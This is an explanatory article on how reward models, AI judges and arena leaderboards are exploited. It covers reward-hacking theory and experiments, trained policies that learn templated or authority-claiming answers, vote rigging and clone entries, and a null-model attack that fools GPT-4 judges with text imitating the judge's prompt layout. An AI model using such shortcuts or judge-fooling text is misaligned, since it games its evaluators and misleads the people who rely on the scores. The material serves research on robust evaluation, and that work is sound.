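# How optimisers exploit fixed selection rules in reward models and benchmark rankings, and which defences help

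## What is a fixed selection rule, and how can it be exploited?

A selection rule is a fixed procedure that turns scores or preferences into a choice or a ranking, such as picking the response with the highest score or ranking models by how often they win. Developers use these rules to train and compare language models because nobody can read and weigh every response by hand. However, the scores are only estimates of quality, and a model trained hard on them tends to learn the errors in those estimates.

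A rubric is a written list of criteria that a second language model uses to mark each answer. Many rubrics contain a generic item such as "well-organized". *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model in training can satisfy this item on every question by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the answer contains. In a rubric of five equally weighted items, the summary earns a fifth of the marks each time. Because the criterion never changes and appears in the rubrics for many different questions, training reinforces the habit at every step and across all those questions at once. The bulleted summary is an illustration, but late in the actual training runs, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

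The rubric mark in this example is a proxy score, which the rule uses but which only approximates true quality. The training algorithm is the optimiser, a term for anything that searches for a better result under the rule, with or without intent. An optimiser can be an algorithm, a sampling procedure, a company that wants its model higher on a leaderboard, or a voter who wants the same thing. Researchers check the proxy against a gold score, the best independent measure of true quality they can get.

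Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a little too strong for language models. In the paper's experiments, the gold score rose for a while before it fell, so a proxy can be a good target up to a point.

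### How preferences become a score

Most scores in this field start from preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a person or an AI system preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

A reward model is trained on these preferences to give any response a numerical score. Developers usually start with an existing language model and add a small output layer that returns a single score for a prompt and a response. They then show the model both responses in each pair and adjust its weights until the preferred response tends to score higher.

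To do this they need a formula that links scores to preferences, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each candidate a strength $r$ and derives the chance that candidate $i$ beats candidate $j$ from the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Suppose one response wins 60% of its comparisons with another. The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, so the gap in strength is ln 1.5, about 0.41. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means a win rate of about 88%. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A reward of 3 is therefore good or bad only in comparison with other rewards.

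Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. The penalty is −ln 0.6, about 0.51, if the reward model scores the preferred response 0.41 higher than the other, and −ln 0.4, about 0.92, if it scores it 0.41 lower. Minimising the average penalty over many thousands of pairs pushes the scores towards agreement with the labels. But the labels don't record why a response was preferred. If the preferred responses in the data happen to be longer, a reward model can lower its penalty by scoring length, and the formula doesn't distinguish this from scoring helpfulness.

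An AI judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare responses, does the same job without this training stage. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt that instructs the judge to compare two answers impartially, avoid favouring the first or longer one, and end with a verdict of "A", "B" or tie. With a rubric, the judge instead returns 1 or 0 for each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. Lambert reports that AI judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on benchmarks of scoring accuracy, though they save the cost of collecting human preferences.

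### What developers do with the score

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward learned from preferences. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

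Developers rarely maximise the score alone. They typically subtract a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model:

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \text{divergence from the starting model}$$

The divergence here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how heavily it is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Its scores are less reliable on text far from what the starting model would produce.

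The best possible solution to this trade-off multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. With β at 0.5, one extra point of reward makes a response about 7.4 times as likely relative to its rivals. The increase is the same whether the extra point is correct or an error in the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by running the solution above backwards. If the optimal model's probabilities follow from the reward, then the reward follows from the probabilities:

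$$r(\text{response}) = \beta \ln \frac{\text{probability under the trained model}}{\text{probability under the starting model}} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term is the same for both and cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. This leaves only the language model's own probabilities. Developers can then train the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one, with larger corrections where the model currently has the order wrong. They no longer need a separate reward model, but the trained model still contains an implicit reward, which remains a source of error because it is fitted to the same labels with the same formula.

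Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the model's weights. The model produces N responses to a prompt, a reward model gives each one a proxy score, and the system returns the response with the highest score. If N is 16, the returned response is on average at about the 94th percentile of the model's own output by proxy score, but its percentile by true quality may differ.

### The same formula on a leaderboard

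An arena ranking is a leaderboard built from users' votes between the responses of two anonymous models. The most prominent is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The site draws two models, and the user sends both a prompt of any kind, then votes for one response, declares a tie or abstains. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes it has collected to estimate each model's strength, and ranks the models by strength.

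Readers of these leaderboards see larger numbers, because the sites borrow the Elo scale from chess. On that scale the formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with every strength multiplied by about 174. The gap of 0.41 from the earlier example becomes about 70 points. Only the scale comes from Elo, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, explain. A true Elo rating gives more weight to recent games, whereas Arena's current method treats all votes alike regardless of when users cast them.

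The gaps between leading models are small. According to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), the first-ranked model on Arena won only 58% of its comparisons with the twentieth. That is a gap of about 56 Elo points, or an average of roughly 3 points per place, so a small error or manipulation can move a model several places.

Reward models and arena rankings both learn strengths from comparisons that other people supply, so false comparisons produce false strengths. Both also put every candidate on a single scale, as though all judges wanted the same thing. Where judges disagree, the Bradley-Terry fit implicitly behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule with well-known weaknesses. The difference that matters to an attacker is that an arena can rank only models that users have compared, while a reward model computes its score from the text and will score a response unlike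 anything in its training data.

### Three routes of exploitation

An optimiser can exploit a scorer without changing it, by searching for candidates that the scorer overrates. RLHF and best-of-N both do this as a side effect of looking for good responses. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from somebody who overestimated the item's value. The bulleted summary is another example. Without any attacker involved, the training algorithm tried many ways of answering and kept a low-effort one that scored well.

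Another way to exploit a selection rule is to corrupt the data or votes behind the score. Somebody who can add or relabel preference pairs can change what a reward model learns, which is known as poisoning. The equivalent on an arena is vote rigging. Min and colleagues simulated adding rigged votes to about 1.7 million historical ones and found that a few hundred could improve a model's rank. The manipulator has to work out which anonymous models are on the screen, but Fleisig and colleagues describe one way round this. Users send prompts only in a language where their favoured model excels, then vote for whichever response is better. Their votes are sincere, but the sample of prompts is skewed towards that model.

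The remaining way to exploit the rule is to change which candidates it compares. A developer might enter a clone, a candidate identical or nearly identical to one already on the list. The clone is no better than the original, but luck in the votes can rank it higher. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* cites an earlier test in which researchers submitted identical copies of models to Arena and found one copy several places above another. A developer with several entries therefore has several chances at a lucky ranking and can advertise the best one. Copies of other companies' models can also help if they usually lose to the developer's own model and usually beat its closest rival.

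These routes need different defences. A more accurate reward model leaves fewer errors for search to exploit, but more accurate scoring does not stop a developer from entering the same model five times.

### Telling exploitation from improvement and from chance

A rising proxy score is what a developer hopes to see, and often it is good news. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the possibilities by treating an AI judge's score as a sum:

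$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

A model can raise its score honestly by improving the true-quality term, or exploit the rule by raising the bias term, which is the part of the score that comes from features such as self-praise or a favoured format. Noise is the judge's random error, such as giving the same answer a slightly different mark on a second reading. It averages out over many responses, so it doesn't push a model in any particular direction, but a rule that keeps only the top score will still tend to pick responses whose scores were raised by noise.

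Reward hacking, in the strict sense, means that true quality falls while the proxy score being optimised keeps rising. Wang and colleagues use a slightly wider formal condition, in which average bias rises while average true quality falls or stays the same. Under either definition, a model that is learning both real skills and shortcuts does not yet count. This is a reasonable convention, but a shortcut can be well established before either definition is met.

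In an ordinary training run, only the sum is visible. Wang and colleagues planted the bias themselves by adding a fixed bonus whenever a response showed a chosen feature. They tracked the score with and without the bonus to see which of the two the model was optimising. Researchers who don't plant a bias need a gold score, and there is no perfect source for one. Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model as the truth and used it to label the training data for smaller ones, which gives exact measurements of an artificial setting. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used the unanimous verdict of three leading models from different companies, which they call a stronger reference and not ground truth. The individual models scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a standard measure of agreement with human graders, which is in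 the range that humans reach with each other.

Yang and colleagues used a single gold judge that cost twenty times as much as the training judge. In their run on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. This divergence is better evidence of exploitation than the gap between the scores, since one judge may simply be stricter. A constant bias in the gold judge would shift all its scores in the same direction, so it could not explain why they fell while the training judge's scores rose. However, a gold judge whose errors changed with the model's style could produce the same pattern, so the researchers also checked which criteria the training judge was over-crediting and read the model's outputs. Both checks suggested that the model was relying on templates.

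## Why does choosing the highest score also choose its errors?

Random error alone can cause the winner's curse, the tendency of the top-scoring candidate to be overrated. Even if a reward model is right on average, a response ranks first out of 100 because it is good, because the model overrated it, or, most often, both.

### A worked example with normal errors

Suppose each response has a true quality V and the reward model adds an error X, so the proxy score is S = V + X. If V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then S has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41.

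The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. With N = 100, the winner's expected proxy score is therefore 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Because V and X have the same distribution, each accounts for half of that score on average, so the winner's expected true quality is about 1.77. The average response has a true quality of 0, while a perfect scorer's pick would average 2.51. The reward model overrates the winner about 99% of the time here, compared with 50% for a response picked at random.

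Gao and colleagues give the general rule for independent normal quality and error. With both means at zero, it is

$$E[V \mid S = s] = s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If the standard deviation of the error doubles to 2, only a fifth of the winning score reflects true quality, and the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a true quality of about 1.12.

A developer who knows the rule can correct the forecast by halving every score, but this leaves the order unchanged, so the same response wins. Pessimistic scoring lowers a candidate's score where the scorer is likely to be wrong. It can change the winner only because it lowers some scores more than others. The same arithmetic applies when a developer privately tests many variants of a model and publishes the best result.

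In this example, more samples always help: the winner's true quality rises to about 2.29 at N = 1,000 and 2.72 at N = 10,000. Gao and colleagues point out that if all errors were like the ones in this example, the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rose. It did fall in their experiments, so real reward models must make errors of some other kind.

### When rare, large errors take over

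A different reward model might score 999 responses in 1,000 perfectly but malfunction on the remaining one, adding a random bonus of between 100 and 1,000,000 points regardless of the response's quality. If a pool contains any such responses, one of them wins, and its true quality is 0 on average. A pool of 100 contains at least one about 10% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 about 63% of the time. The table shows the average true quality of the winner.

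| N | Perfect scorer | Normal errors | Rare malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Given two random responses, the malfunctioning scorer ranks the better one first 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% for the scorer with normal errors. The malfunctioning scorer would therefore do better on a test of accuracy on random pairs, but using it to pick the highest-scoring of 10,000 responses would gain nothing.

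The malfunction is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows, so extreme values are uncommon but not negligible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with such errors, the benefit of selecting responses that score above a threshold can shrink to zero as the threshold rises without limit. Increasing N in best-of-N has a similar effect, because a response then needs a higher score to win.

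The theorem requires quality V and error X to be independent, and V to have a finite mean. X must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. This means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, the cause is almost always one huge error and not two fairly large ones:

$$\frac{P(X_1+X_2>x)}{P(X>x)} \to 2 \quad \text{as } x \to \infty$$

Finally, exceptional quality must be much rarer than exceptional error. For some exponent p greater than 1,

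$$\frac{t^{p}\,P(V>t)}{P(X>t)} \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

Under these conditions, the average quality of the responses above the threshold approaches the average for all responses. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The last condition is essential because, if V had the same heavy-tailed distribution as X, the earlier symmetry argument would still apply, and half of a high score would, on average, come from V.

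Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average quality of the selected responses rises without limit if quality has no upper limit and the error is independent of quality, with a tail that falls away fast enough, as a normal distribution's does. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyse the case where quality has a maximum, as it does when an answer is either right or wrong. With independent normal errors, the average quality of best-of-N selections approaches the maximum as N grows. With errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average for unselected responses.

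Both reassuring results depend on error being independent of quality. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and always score 1, while the incorrect ones score 0 on average, with a normal error of standard deviation 1. A single sample is correct 50% of the time. Best-of-3 raises this to 71%, but best-of-10 is correct only 44% of the time, and best-of-100 almost never. With enough samples, at least one incorrect answer nearly always scores above 1. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for normal errors whose spread varies with quality. As N grows, the winner's quality approaches whichever level has the largest spread, even if that is the worst one. In one of their simulations, best-of-N failed even though the scorer ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

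### How far best-of-N moves from the original model

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the new output and the original, the same quantity that developers penalise in RLHF. For a new distribution P over responses y and an original distribution Q, it is

$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

To calculate the KL divergence, we find how many times more likely each response from the new distribution has become, take the natural logarithm, and average over those responses. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0 nats. If every response the new model gives is twice as likely as before, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

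For best-of-N the calculation needs no knowledge of the language model. Rank all of the model's possible output by proxy score and let u be a response's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A response at position u wins if the other N − 1 samples all fall below it, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the N samples could be the winner, so the winner's position has density $N u^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

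$$KL \le \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

At N = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. Selection makes the winning response about 37 times as likely on geometric average, and no response can become more than 100 times as likely. The formula is exact when no two responses tie and an upper bound otherwise, because ties reduce the divergence. If a model always writes the same response, for example, best-of-N changes nothing. The bound grows slowly, to 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and 10 at N = 60,000.

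These small KL divergences can allow large gains in reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average by more than σ√(2·KL). At 3.6 nats the limit is 2.69 standard deviations, and best-of-100 with a perfect scorer achieves 2.51. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found that on a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-N came close to the highest reward possible for its KL divergence, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms fell well short. This efficiency helps only if the reward is correct. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that the loss from training on a proxy instead of the true reward grows as the proxy's errors get larger and as developers weaken the KL penalty.

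A small KL divergence is no guarantee of safety if the scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. The construction is simple. Pick a very high score t and make responses above it more common, so that they appear with probability c/t. These responses each score at least t, so they raise the average by about c. The divergence is roughly

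$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(S>t)}$$

If the tail is exponential, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and the required divergence from the original model stays constant. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. When the high scores come from error and true quality is light-tailed, a model this close to the original can be only slightly better.

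This proves that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of these, the 7-billion-parameter Starling, gave 16,000 ordinary responses scores that looked close to normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have taken about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so an optimiser would have gained very little for that many nats. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a light-tailed score is only indirect evidence about the error it contains.

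### The rise and fall of the gold score

In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that established the usual pattern, using models from the GPT-3 family. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold score changed.

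The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's average score set to zero, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$\text{best-of-N: } R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Since KL is d squared, the curve reaches zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For example, if the gold score peaked at N = 32 (2.5 nats), the curve would predict no remaining gain at around N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000 to test it. Passing that test is stronger evidence for the formula than fitting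 the data used to choose it.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a similar result, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

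Larger proxies had a smaller β, and their gold scores declined more slowly. More preference data also helped, but proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because its gold score started higher, but the score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues studied the question again with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with each proxy. This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the results clearly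 rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The pattern also held with noisy labels, when about a third of the 300,000 preferences differed from the gold model's true order.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the curve from reinforcement learning to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The curve fitted well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

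Independent normal errors would slow the gold score's rise but not make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward length keeps giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues use their theorems to reach a compatible explanation. The reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, so they suspect that error and quality are dependent, and that the most overrated responses tend to have features people dislike. They do not rule out heavy-tailed errors in the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

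The 2022 curves may understate the drop in quality as people would judge it. The gold and proxy models came from the same family, so they may have shared flaws that comparing their scores would not reveal.

### Defining the point where hacking begins

Khalaf and colleagues formally define this rise and fall in true reward for methods that select among samples without retraining. They consider methods with a setting θ, such as N, where raising θ raises both the expected proxy score and the KL divergence. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if every setting above some value θ† has a lower expected true reward than θ† itself. The largest such value is the hacking threshold. Because the definition compares each setting with the best one, not with the original model, a system can be past its threshold and still be better than no selection.

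The paper that introduces HedgeTune, a method for choosing N, also argues in a theorem that the expected true reward either moves in one direction as N increases or turns exactly once. The reward can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, the last of which the paper calls reward grokking. HedgeTune relies on this result because a single peak is easy to find in practice.

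As stated, however, the theorem is too broad. It covers any true reward that is bounded and never negative, and it is possible to construct one that breaks the rule. Let the average true reward of a response at position u in the proxy ranking be

$$r(u) = u - 1.95u^2 + 1.1056u^3$$

The expected reward of best-of-N is then 0.126 at N = 1, 0.134 at N = 2, 0.131 at N = 5 and 0.152 at N = 100. Somebody who stopped increasing N when the reward first fell would settle on N = 2 and miss the larger gain at N = 100.

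Gui and colleagues give a condition that does work. If the average true reward r(u) rises to a single peak and then falls as u increases, the best-of-N curve has at most one peak. More generally, the best-of-N curve can have fewer turning points than r(u) but never more. It can therefore decline only if r(u) declines somewhere, which developers can check.

### Checking the top of the ranking

The link between the two curves is the same density that gave the KL bound:

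$$\text{expected true reward of best-of-N} = \int_0^1 r(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

At N = 100, about 63% of winners come from the top 1% of the ranking. Tests that average over all responses barely measure this region, so the malfunctioning scorer could be 99.9% accurate and still useless at large N. Gui and colleagues propose measuring the region directly with tail excess, which is the average true quality of the top-scoring slice minus the average for all responses. A negative value means that the responses the reward model scores highest are worse on average than random ones. Tail excess uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't change it.

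They applied it to public data with 32 responses per prompt, where a checker could determine whether each answer was correct. Of the 65 combinations of thirteen reward models and five tasks, six had a negative tail excess, all on the same Python programming benchmark. Only one combination showed a statistically clear rise and fall, with accuracy peaking at N = 2 and dropping by about 6 percentage points by N = 32. Three others got worse from the start, including one whose reward model had 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem.

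In a separate test on mathematics problems with up to 256 answers each, Gui and colleagues found no clear decline when the reward models received the question and answer in the normal way. This result is much milder than the 2022 curves, perhaps because the proxies were stronger and the values of N smaller. It suggests that decline at moderate N is now limited to particular tasks and models.

To test whether tail excess predicts when a cap on N will help, they split each combination's data in half. They used one half to calculate tail excess and choose the cap, and the other to check whether the cap helped. They then swapped the halves, giving 130 tests in total, and the cap clearly helped in nine. Tail excess identified these nine with an AUC of 0.983, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen case where the cap helped as riskier than one where it did not. Guessing would score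 0.5. Ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.972, and the difference could easily be due to chance. For the six combinations with a negative tail excess, capping N raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points over best-of-32, almost exactly the same gain as a form of soft best-of-N.

The high AUC shows that tail excess can identify which reward models need a cap on which tasks, but it does not measure how precisely one can predict the N at which decline begins. The method also needs correct answers to compare against. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.355, which is a reason to be cautious about judging a reward model by the tail of its scores alone.

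A test that finds no fault also applies only up to the number of samples tested. If a reward model's fault affects only the top fraction δ of its ranking, it can change the result of best-of-N by at most Nδ times the range of true quality. A fault in the top 0.01% would change accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points at N = 32, which is too small for most tests to detect. At N = 10,000, about 63% of winners would come from that top 0.01%.

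## Which shortcuts do reward models and AI judges reward?

A shortcut is a feature that raises a response's score without making the response better. The best-known shortcuts are length, list formatting and a confident or flattering tone. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures the effect of paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words copied from the question.

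### How a scorer learns a shortcut

Many shortcuts start as a modest imbalance in the training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 preference pairs from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response contained a list, the labellers chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These choices may have been sensible, since lists are easy to read and the responses with them may also have had better content.

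A fixed selection rule can exaggerate a preference even when the reward model has learned it accurately. Suppose a reward model could detect only whether a response contained a list. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it would minimise its penalty by scoring lists ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, higher than responses without them. This gap correctly predicts how often the labellers chose lists, but a rule that takes the higher score would pick the list every time. In RLHF with β at 0.5, the same gap would multiply the odds of a list over an equally good prose answer by about 3.6.

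Real reward models take the whole text as input, so Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how much each feature affects their choices. A language model rewrote responses to add more of one feature, then rewrote them again to remove it, so that both versions had any side effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The models under test chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time.

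Lists were the least serious problem. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, so people must have favoured the lists too. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon and vague answers, which is worse than chance. AI judges chose the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites an analysis of DPO that traces reliance on shortcuts to two properties of the data. Either a feature is more common in preferred responses on average, or it tends to occur together with real quality. More careful labelling would remove only some of this reliance, because even perfectly accurate labels would leave the second correlation in place. Attackers can also create an imbalance deliberately by poisoning the data.

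Reward models can also be biased against longer answers. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), the standard reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions to maths problems, so a fixed length penalty would have made these models worse.

AI judges can also mistake tidy presentation for quality. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, compared a judge's marks for software with those of human experts. The judge gave one program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while the expert gave it 1. The program never released the memory it used and would eventually have crashed under load. In another case, the judge noticed code that silently discarded every error and praised it as defensive.

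### How accuracy falls when only the wording changes

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models stay accurate when the wording changes but the right choice doesn't. They started from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher, and designed 28 changes that should not change which response is better. Some were mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitated everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or repeated translation into Spanish and back. The rest targeted particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program. They applied most changes equally to both responses, so any loss of style should not have favoured either one.

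Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on altered versions of a test, and accuracy fell substantially across models of every size and type. Under the more adversarial changes, it often dropped below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original test lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

Some of the original accuracy on maths problems came from formatting. In every RewardBench maths pair, the correct response puts its final answer in a box, while the incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. A scorer could therefore have passed much of the original test by recognising the box. However, 73% is still well above chance, so the model had learned more than the format.

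*SteerRM* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, RM-Bench. Many reward models did little better than guessing on its hard pairs, which control for style.

### One constant answer that beat real models

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues entered a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the question, in three benchmarks that used GPT-4 as the judge. A human judge would give such a model a win rate of zero, but it outscored the best verified models of the time on all three benchmarks.

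| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified real model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, score | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues first tried submitting the same message for every question, either praising its own accuracy or telling the judge to pick it. On AlpacaEval, these messages won less than 1% of the time. The researchers succeeded with text that imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions, which made the judge misread where the response ended and compare a pair of dummy answers instead of the real ones. This text alone achieved a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. They then improved it by random search, making small changes to an opening string and keeping those that made the judge more likely to choose the response.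 They used public questions for the search, so the attack did not require access to the benchmark's questions.

The text worked whether it appeared first or second, so randomising the order of the responses would not have stopped it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) uses this randomisation in part of its comparison of 21 more recent judges.

Judges have changed since 2024, but cruder tricks still worked on some of them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured how often judges accepted a meaningless answer as correct. GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone in up to 35% of cases, and two large open models accepted the words "Thought process:" in 60–90%. The paper also introduces judges trained to reject such answers.

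A later audit, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), gave open judges 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer to 471 maths problems. xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, a general model released in 2026, accepted each on at most 1.5%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released the same year, rejected almost all the other answers but accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of problems. These audits used much simpler attacks than the null model's, so they do not show whether an attack like that would fool a current judge.

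### Which shortcut does training find?

A flaw in the judge matters in training only if the model happens to try it. Lyu and colleagues turned this into a prediction for GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They define the exposure of a pattern as the number of rewarded responses it should earn per training step at the start:

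$$\text{exposure} = \text{responses per step} \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Propensity is how often the policy, the model in training, produces a shortcut, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts that shortcut as a correct answer. Multiplying the two by the number of responses per step gives the exposure, which is the expected number of times the judge accepts the shortcut in each step. In one run with 256 responses per step, the policy claimed special authority for its answer in 2.13% of responses, and the judge accepted the claim 61% of the time, for an exposure of about 3.3. The judge accepted an empty claim of proof 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.59% of responses, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy learned to exploit the claim of authority first.

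The original policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward, while a hidden checker recorded which answers were correct.

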